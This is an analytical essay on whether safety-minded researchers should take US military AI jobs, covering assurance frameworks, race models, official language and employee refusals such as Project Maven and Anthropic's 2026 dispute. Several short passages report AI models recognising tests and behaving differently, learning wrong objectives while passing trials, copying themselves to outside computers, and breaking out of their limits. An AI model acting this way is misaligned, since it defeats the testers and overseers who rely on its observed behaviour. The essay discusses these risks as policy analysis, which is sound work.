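People who design assurance for the military say they want to speed up fielding. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the Department of Defense, whose AI office employed most of the paper's writers. Developers state what a system must achieve without unacceptable risk, collect evidence that it does, and submit the argument for approval. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it when it changes. The paper calls clear and consistent requirements the "primary means of acceleration". *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) similarly calls for a readiness score that shows commanders when they can deploy a system "with confidence".

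CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. Agencies now restrict what models can access and do. A planning model would be more useful if it were connected to command systems, and a hacking model would be more useful with direct access to the internet. Agencies will want to grant that access once they believe the models are aligned, so favorable results from an alignment tester could lead them to lift a restriction.

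Suppose forces use a system 100 times a month and it fails in 2 percent of uses, an average of two failures a month. Testers then help engineers halve the failure rate to 1 percent. If this reassures commanders and they start using the system 300 times a month, expected failures rise to three a month.

The result also depends on what the extra uses replace. If forces would otherwise have carried out those 200 missions with an older method that fails 3 percent of the time, the improvement reduces total failures from eight a month to three. The objection is strongest when trust leads forces to attempt missions that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

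Testers can also reduce failures by keeping bad systems out of service. In a hypothetical group of ten systems, eight fail in 0.5 percent of uses and two fail in 8 percent, so the average failure rate is again 2 percent. Testing is the only way to tell the systems apart, and it does not improve them. Commanders use each untested system 100 times and each system that has passed its tests 300 times.

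| What happens | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Nobody tests the systems | 20 |
| Testers find both bad systems and block them | 12 |
| Testers find both, but commanders still use each one 100 times | 28 |
| Testers find and block one, and the other passes | 36 |
| Testers pass all ten | 60 |

A tester who can block release can reverse the result, but only if the tests are good. In this example, catching only one of the two bad systems is worse than not testing at all, because commanders use the other one 300 times after it wrongly passes. These numbers are invented, and imperfect testing would look better if commanders responded less strongly to a pass.

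Kapusta and colleagues propose a process in which a system cannot advance until designated reviewers accept the argument for it. But the process doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, and it lets developers set the criteria for acceptance. An applicant for a testing job could ask who can refuse a system and when someone last did.

### Whether trust leads to use

The tripling in the example is a guess, and the best available experiment measures something slightly different. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine invented cases of the Army using AI in a large war. The cases varied in features such as precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation.

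On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. So testers who document high precision and officials who write credible rules may both make officers more willing to rely on AI.

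That does not show that they would use it three times as often. The officers reported their trust in hypothetical systems, not decisions about whether to use real ones. Lushenko also argued in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve systems they distrust. If they do, better assurance may increase use less than the objection assumes.

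A formal model of competition between AI developers, built by the political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues, gives another reason for doubt. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that in the model, when a discovery makes AI safer, companies accept some extra risk to gain performance, much as drivers with seat belts may drive faster. Competition can make companies give up the whole safety gain. But total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

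In this model, safety improvements help most when developers are already pushing performance about as far as they can, because they have little room to take more risk. If the same holds for armed forces, the acceleration objection is weaker for jobs with a reckless employer than with a careful one. A department that would field a model within 30 days whatever the tests found won't field it much sooner because a tester approves, so any fault the tester fixes is mostly a gain. Good test results would speed up fielding more in a cautious service that is waiting for evidence. The comparison is loose, though, because the model is about companies building AI. The model also leaves out safety improvements that open up new uses, such as the internet access that CNAS describes.

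### Khlaaf and Myers West on borrowed safety terms

Assurance could also speed up fielding by lowering the standard a system has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organizations have weakened military standards in this way. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

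Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let public institutions decide how much to accept.

Safety engineers express such limits as failure rates. On one standard scale, the strictest level allows fewer than one failure in every 10,000 times a system is needed, while the loosest allows up to one in ten. The invented system, which still fails in 1 percent of uses after its improvement, would be at the better end of the loosest level.

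Khlaaf and Myers West then show how AI developers changed the meaning of established terms. In older industries, a safety case shows that a particular system in a particular setting meets a preset limit. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to set the limits. Developers also make claims they don't quantify, such as that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures. In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to an intruder. AI developers use the term to mean probing a model until it gives harmful answers. A military official who hears these terms could assume that the AI system meets the standards they originally implied.

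Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group set up to develop a way to evaluate generative AI for military use. It assessed the models' general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods to particular uses, and it ended with a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Israel's use of language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. Mistakes in the transcripts or translations could then pass into other systems that recommended targets. Another Israeli program used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, a method that would miss children without phones.

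There is strong evidence that the words have changed meaning, but weaker evidence that this change lowered military standards, because neither example shows that AI safety language led to a decision to field a system. The department's January 2026 strategy openly accepted imperfect alignment, so leaders who want speed apparently don't need safety terms to disguise that goal.

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that the older methods are not enough for modern AI. CNAS describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery in 1991 let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. After failures like that, engineers developed tests that work reasonably well for conventional software, partly because they can trace its rules. They cannot do this with a neural network, which learns its behavior from data. A targeting model might learn the wrong objective and still pass every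 trial, and a more capable version would be better at finding the wrong targets. Alignment researchers try to detect such faults, which counting test failures can miss.

Concern about alignment has also slowed military adoption at least once. CNAS attributes the dispute between Anthropic and the department partly to different views on how to handle unreliable or misaligned models, and warns that such disagreements can become a significant barrier to adoption.

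This reply justifies adding new tests but not dropping the old limits. If nobody can show that a targeting model meets a strict limit, Khlaaf and Myers West can say that the military should not use it for targeting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York take a position in between. They agree that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted from established practice. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to show that they made careful decisions throughout the design, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

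But Feakins and colleagues think developers can repair the method by identifying hazards from the start and updating the case until the system leaves service. Kapusta and colleagues' framework already does much of this, so its main weakness is the missing limits. A safety-motivated insider could help by pressing for a maximum failure rate for each use, set by someone who does not report to the program's manager.

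### What military research grants pay for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that even when researchers take defense money only for basic research, meaning work without a specific application in mind, their work still serves military aims. They started with 46,175 calls for grant proposals from a US government website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept only the PDF files from the Defense Department, which left 7,187 documents. To help choose which ones to read closely, they built a searchable database, grouped calls that the department reissued from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages by topic.

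The calls often attach a military purpose to research they label basic. One 2024 fellowship for professors invited "blue sky" ideas but required a connection to long-term national security needs, and it aimed to train students for defense work. An Army call for laser sensing research mentioned artillery targeting as a possible use. Some Navy and Air Force calls made little distinction between basic and applied research.

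The study also traces how the department's view of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, changed. In a 2018 call for proposals, the department criticized the method's "crippling fragility", and it banned deep learning from proposals in several calls around that time. By 2024, the fellowship program mentioned AI in its descriptions of applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. The neuroscience topic once included helping soldiers recover from brain injuries, but later versions focused on ideas for AI and on connecting soldiers to AI systems.

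Many funding calls described a method's strengths, then named a problem that stopped it from working in realistic conditions and used that problem to justify more funding. Safety problems can be used in the same way. A 2022 DARPA call for research on trustworthy autonomous systems described trust as key to the Defense Department's success in adopting autonomy. A researcher who won that grant would be doing safety research, but DARPA's stated reason for funding it was wider use of autonomy.

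The study presents its analysis as indicative and does not claim to cover the whole collection. It examines calls for proposals, not awards, so it cannot show what researchers built or whether any of it reached a weapon. A professor may add a sentence about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the same research as before. The study is good evidence that the label "basic" does not separate research from military aims, but much weaker evidence that any particular grant sped up military AI.

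Researchers can also influence the department, because it adopts ideas already popular among them. A program manager who writes the calls for proposals could use this tendency to direct money toward detecting hidden triggers in AI models, as TrojAI did.

### How much one employee can speed up

Widder and colleagues note that the Defense Department was arguably the first major investor in AI. It still funds a lot of university research, and it provided 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding, according to the university's 2023 figures. But it no longer pays for most frontier AI progress. For 2024 it requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing, less than 2 percent of the $100 billion cost of a single computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing.

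A government employee is therefore likely to speed up military adoption far more than general AI progress. If a tester cuts the approval time for a model from nine months to six, every unit waiting for the model gets it three months earlier. The company that built it will probably still release its next model on the same date. Military contracts bring the company some revenue, but one tester's effect on that revenue must be tiny.

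The balance is different for people who work on the models themselves. An engineer at an AI company who trains a general model to follow military instructions more reliably may improve it for every customer. A DARPA manager who funds a new training method could affect the whole field if the results become public. The advice to avoid research that raises general capabilities applies more to these jobs.

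### Loss of control and present wars

Someone who fears losing control of AI should care mostly about a small number of military uses. CNAS singles out models with strong hacking skills, which might copy themselves to outside computers, and models that help build their successors, which could pass on their own faults. Giving either kind more access too early could cause irreversible harm. Approving a supply-planning model three months sooner would hardly affect the risk of losing control.

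For this person, the worst thing a tester can do is pass a deceptive model. In some of Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so an informed tester might not accept a clean result as enough to pass a model. Replacing that tester with someone less informed could therefore increase the danger, even if it slowed adoption a little.

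Someone who opposes a current war also has to count the harm from strikes that go as planned. Suppose the ten invented systems are all weapons and every use is a strike. When testers block both bad systems, failures fall from 20 to 12, but strikes that go as planned rise from 980 to 2,388. If the war is unjust, the testers have helped to more than double the number of wrongful strikes.

If the testing job came with real power to keep dangerous models off classified networks, the researcher who fears loss of control would have a good reason to take it, but the opponent of the war could still reasonably decline.

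## Whether insiders calm or strengthen the language of an AI race

Safety-motivated people in defense jobs can influence how officials think about AI as well as which systems enter service. An official who sees AI as a race has little reason to wait for a tester's results. People who favor taking these jobs hope insiders can talk officials out of this view. Opponents fear insiders will strengthen it, even when they try to warn about the technology itself.

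### How a warning becomes a reason to race

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitization. It begins when someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of the state or of something else people value. If an audience accepts the claim, whether that audience is the public, a legislature or a few senior officials, leaders can take measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights. The threat may be real. But once people treat an issue as a matter of survival, they stop weighing it against other concerns as they would in ordinary politics, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally regarded as a failure.

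President Trump made this kind of claim in an order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He wanted federal action against laws that states had passed in the ordinary way.

A claim about survival can also support slowing down. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Sanders saw the technology itself as the threat, whereas Trump was concerned about a rival country. When insiders warn about the technology, their audience may be thinking about the rival.

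Suppose the researcher takes the defense job and writes in a briefing that a future model could shut down a country's power grid and might escape its operators' control. The researcher means that nobody should connect such a model to anything until the tests improve. A planner who has studied China's armed forces for 20 years focuses on the power grid and writes in a summary that the first country to build this model could black out its enemies. A general who reads only the summary asks how soon the United States can have one. Nobody has lied, but a warning that AI could be catastrophic has become an argument for having it first. Szilard and Einstein's letter about a German atomic bomb had a similar result, and Aschenbrenner makes both arguments in his forecast of a government AGI project.

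Some people who want the military to take AI risk seriously would use the race framing instead of resisting it. They would describe alignment itself as the race and count misaligned AI among the hostile powers. That might be easy to defend in Washington. But officials who want to be first to align a powerful system also need a powerful system, so they could fund work on both alignment and capabilities, and speed up both.

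*Against racing to AGI* (2025) shows why the framing matters for safety staff. It defines a state as racing if its main aim in AI is to develop AGI before anyone else. Such a state will avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow its competitors. It will see a tester who delays a release as helping the other side. The paper argues that racing is bad policy even for a government that cares only about its own national interest.

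### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push developers to neglect safety even if they understand the danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

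A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

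*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full hostility and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of *s* = lead/*e*, up to 1, where the lead is its margin over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. With full hostility (*e* = 1), a team that leads by only 0.1 accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster.

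The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for four races:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when skill matters more or the teams are less hostile, and it usually rises with more teams. Surprisingly, information also makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' choose a moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader who can see a rival close behind.

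The pattern has exceptions. When hostility is low and skill counts for little, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own, as in the table's third row. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The model treats safety only as a disadvantage, but a participant in the online discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that developers may need some safety for a system to work at all. Another suggestion there was to add a government regulator to the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A faulty targeting system, however, would mostly harm people who had no part in building it. Military AI also arrives as a long series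 of systems, so the race may have no single finish line.

Still, the model suggests that explaining the risks may not be enough to slow a race, since every team in it already knows the exact chance of disaster and cuts safety anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches an even bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These results depend heavily on their assumptions, but they suggest that an insider may need to change more than officials' estimate of the danger. Hostility between the rivals, the advantage gained by cutting safety and beliefs about who is ahead may all matter more.

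### How insiders could slow a race

Analysts of foreign AI programs have the most direct influence on beliefs about who is ahead. They could make the race safer by correcting officials who underestimate their own country's lead. The model seems to imply that analysts should keep quiet, because information raises the risk, but its teams are either ignorant or correct, while real officials can be wrong. Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.4, officials think it is 0.1, and hostility is at its maximum. If the officials follow the model's rule, they accept a 90 percent risk when 60 percent would be enough to stay ahead.

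Accurate reporting by insiders could also strengthen the language of a race. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. An honest analyst would have to report that too. Good news does not always calm people, either. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than many Americans had feared, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

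Insiders can also help governments talk to each other. Helen Toner, the director of CSET, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". But they can agree on some points, as when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A software tester cannot start such talks, but negotiators need people who know what each side could verify, as they needed Hans Bethe for the test ban. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

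Insiders can also present the risks in terms officers already care about. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first autonomous weapons directive, did this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He asked what an AI system would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Scharre thinks armed forces don't necessarily want to remove people from such decisions but that competition pushes them to. An officer who doesn't share a researcher's fear of superintelligence may still worry about a machine starting a war by mistake. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of national security practitioners, 62 percent ranked AI speeding up operations beyond human command among their top three military concerns.

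People who favor working with the military also argue that an insider need not persuade all of it. They think perhaps ten of its many headquarters, each with its own interests, have the standing and money to change how the rest see AI. A warning from officers would also carry weight with members of the public who might dismiss one from a technology company. This is plausible, but a contractor with a new weapon to sell can approach the same ten headquarters.

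### How insiders could make it worse

A safety office needs money, and appealing to fear of a rival is a good way to get it. Toner told Wiblin that "China bad" was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on, and that they could support a measure because it would hurt China without being clear about what it was for. An insider who wants 20 more testers might therefore write that China will field deceptive models first unless the department hires them. If that works, the sentence about China remains in the budget documents, where officials seeking money for weapons programs can quote it.

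Secrecy makes such claims harder to correct. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a plan for the NSA and two other agencies to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since developers could otherwise train models to pass the test or to score just below the threshold. But it also means outside researchers cannot tell officials when the benchmark exaggerates what a model can do.

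Threat claims can also rest on very little evidence. In remarks published by the research group FAR.AI as *National Security & Defense*, Steve Kelly wondered whether President Xi might trust AI more than his own generals in a crisis. He acknowledged that this would contradict Chinese doctrine but was "not so certain" about that doctrine. His listeners could hear that he was unsure and disagree with him. If the same claim appeared in a secret assessment, a later summary could leave out the uncertainty, and only people with access could object.

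Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive each other's intentions. Chinese officials who learn that well-known AI safety researchers have joined the Pentagon might conclude that the United States is taking accidents seriously, or that it is preparing to deploy something powerful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy about a program's capabilities could make some races safer, but they caution that it can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

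If rivals learn that American officials badly want to prevent an AI disaster, they could also demand concessions in return for cooperating. That seems a weak reason to avoid these jobs, because a world in which China sometimes helps to slow AI in exchange for concessions would probably be safer than one in which neither government tries to slow it.

Clumsy persuasion can also do lasting damage. Briefings that work at a technology company may fail in a military headquarters, and officials who decide that AI safety is science fiction may not listen to the next person who raises it. Even an agency that accepts the argument could respond with a large, expensive program that achieves nothing.

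Which effect is stronger depends a lot on the job. A tester who reports that a detector fails in 1 percent of trials gives little support to people who favor a race. An analyst who estimates when China will build AGI, or a well-known researcher who asks Congress for money, could easily increase the pressure to race. For the analyst and the researcher, how they word a forecast and state its uncertainty is part of the safety work.

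### What national security practitioners already believe

Insiders can spread concern about AI only where it is lacking. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and published the results in September. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87 percent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10 percent or higher. The median estimate was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

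The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, and about 34 of them (61 percent) rated the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates might have been slightly below their own limits.

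Only 26 percent of respondents put the chance of the catastrophe itself at 10 percent or more. Many people who expect AI to operate outside human control must therefore expect something less deadly, such as officials gradually handing over decisions until nobody can easily take them back.

These figures cannot show how common such views are across the national security workforce. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and all the respondents were based in the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence under present conditions, supported the survey as a partner. This is another reason to treat the answers as the views of an interested group,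 though it does not make them wrong.

Within that group, concern was common, but few were confident that institutions could act on it. In written comments, respondents said the government had no threshold or procedure for deciding how to respond to signs of lost control. Many also said it could not test AI systems independently. When asked to name the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response.

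They were divided about racing as well. Thirty-two percent leaned toward safety over speed, 29 percent leaned toward speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. In written comments, some emphasized winning the competition, while others favored arms control even if it meant less capable systems. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent were opposed.

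One explanation for the gap between concern and preparation is that the worried people do not hold influential posts, in which case promoting a few of them could change policy. Another is that competition makes even worried leaders go along with the race, as it does the teams in the race model. In that case, promotions would do less than talks with rivals. The survey cannot settle which explanation is right, because it included former under secretaries and retired generals who had held considerable authority but may not have been worried about AI when they held it.

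On either explanation, a new employee who mainly contributes worry would add little, and one who could write the missing procedure would add much more. That employee might specify which officer must disconnect a model from a secret network after a particular warning sign, and within how many minutes. This is ordinary staff work and does not require describing AI as a race.

### Official language since 2025

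Official language has moved away from safety. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks instead of bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included comparing American AI with adversaries' AI. In November, President Trump described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which set up a program to use AI in science.

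However, an organization's name is weak evidence about its work. The British institute kept studying loss of control, and in August 2026 it published a report on one of that summer's incidents in which AI models broke out of their limits. The draft SAFE AI Act would expand the American center's powers. Staff who stayed through the renaming could not keep the word "safety" in the name, but they may have preserved much of the safety work.

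On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which orders agencies across the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Vincent, Trump's staff suggested that the term would commit the government to accelerating the technology against its adversaries. The change does not reflect a new technical milestone or alter existing AI regulations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

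Until then, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, and many of them fear it. A tester who writes in an official report that the department should not build superintelligence would now seem to be objecting to all of its AI. The tester can still describe the danger in other words, but the description will be longer and easier to misread.

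Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about its AI supply-chain agreement, and six of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", though on December 4 he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

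The Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office also aims to create an "SI-First" military. Its existing programs and partnerships were to continue without interruption, so the renaming changed the office's work less than its public language, which foreign governments can read even though they can't see its test reports.

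Political leaders made these changes, and nothing suggests that safety-motivated insiders caused them or had much chance to stop them. It has also become harder to find out who works in the office. By late November its redesigned website listed only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that the program's director had left that post and suggested that several other senior roles were unfilled.

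## Collective refusal, from Project Maven to 2026

Staff inside the government had little chance of stopping the change in official language. Some AI workers have tried to pressure the Pentagon from outside by collectively refusing military work. When one person declines a job, the employer can usually hire someone else, but a large enough group can leave the job unfilled.

### Why numbers can matter

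Suppose a targeting program needs eight computer vision specialists, and 20 suitable people have clearances. The program can still fill every post if 12 of them refuse, but each refusal after that leaves one more post empty. Someone who considers only their own choice may take the job because one refusal would change nothing, and if all 20 reason this way, the program gets its full team. Any shortage lasts only until the employer trains or clears more people, so refusal works best where the skill is rare and slow to acquire.

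A refusal can also prompt others to refuse. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will act alone, another will act once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 are acting. But if the second person needs to see two others act first, only the first person acts, even though the crowd's opinions are almost the same. A public resignation could therefore set off a large protest at one company and none at another, and managers could easily mistake the silence for consent. People who underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, as the computer science students did, will also wait longer to speak up.

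Over time, refusals may create a norm against weapons work that could outlast the protest that started it. If programmers come to see such work as shameful, fewer of them will apply, and employers will have to pay more or hire less skilled people.

The same norm can leave the work to people who see nothing wrong with it. Suppose 100 of a company's 200 model engineers would object to removing a safeguard. If 60 of them resign and only one in five of their replacements would object, the company is left with 52 objectors, about a quarter of its model engineers. The next manager who wants to remove a safeguard will meet roughly half as much resistance. A petition avoids this loss because the signers keep their jobs, but it puts little pressure on the company unless managers believe that some signers will leave.

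### Google and Project Maven

Google won its Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement that helped conceal Google's role. The Intercept reported in June 2018 that the Defense Department wanted machine learning to help analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones and better target strikes on the Islamic State. Google said it was supplying open-source software that flagged objects for people to review, and that the uses were non-offensive. Executives described the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

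Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019.

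A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI principles that committed Google not to build AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. This was less than the employees had asked for. The principles could still allow a detector that sorts drone video, since its main purpose isn't to injure people, even if the video later guides a strike.

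The principles affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. By the end of 2022 it had accepted a share of the successor contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

In February 2025, after six years and eight months, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its public principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change partly by citing global competition for AI leadership.

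Maven continued after the promise, with Palantir taking over the work. In May 2025 the department raised the maximum it could spend on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. The program might have grown just as much if Google had stayed, but the protest clearly didn't end it or keep it small.

The protest at Google may have delayed Maven. A member of the Maven team thought so and blamed resistance at Google for deaths in Kabul, but that person had a motive to blame the protesters, and the team kept using Google's algorithms for months after the company left. The protest did keep Google's engineers out of openly military AI for several years. That was a success for employees who wanted above all not to contribute to killing, but there is little sign that it led to fewer AI-assisted strikes.

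Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company cracked down on internal communication after the protest, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018, a few weeks after Google's decision, the Future of Life Institute published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Its premise is that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, and call on governments to pass laws against them. When the institute announced the pledge, more than 160 organizations and about 2,400 individuals had signed, including DeepMind, its three founders and Elon Musk.

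The pledge is narrower than the Google employees' letter. A signer could build software that finds targets for a human commander without breaking the pledge, so the original Maven work would not have broken it. The pledge also has no monitoring, reporting or penalties.

Nobody appears to have measured whether signers kept their word. A researcher could compare the signers' later jobs and contracts with those of similar people who did not sign. But much of the relevant work is secret, and the signers were probably unlikely to build these weapons anyway, so a low rate of weapons work among them would not show that the pledge caused it.

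The word "support" makes compliance even harder to judge. Google, which owns DeepMind, and SpaceX, which Musk runs, have agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Whether providing a general model supports autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon uses it, which outsiders cannot see.

### Anthropic's refusal

The main refusal of 2026 came from a company rather than its staff. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.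 Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

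On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

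Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close here".

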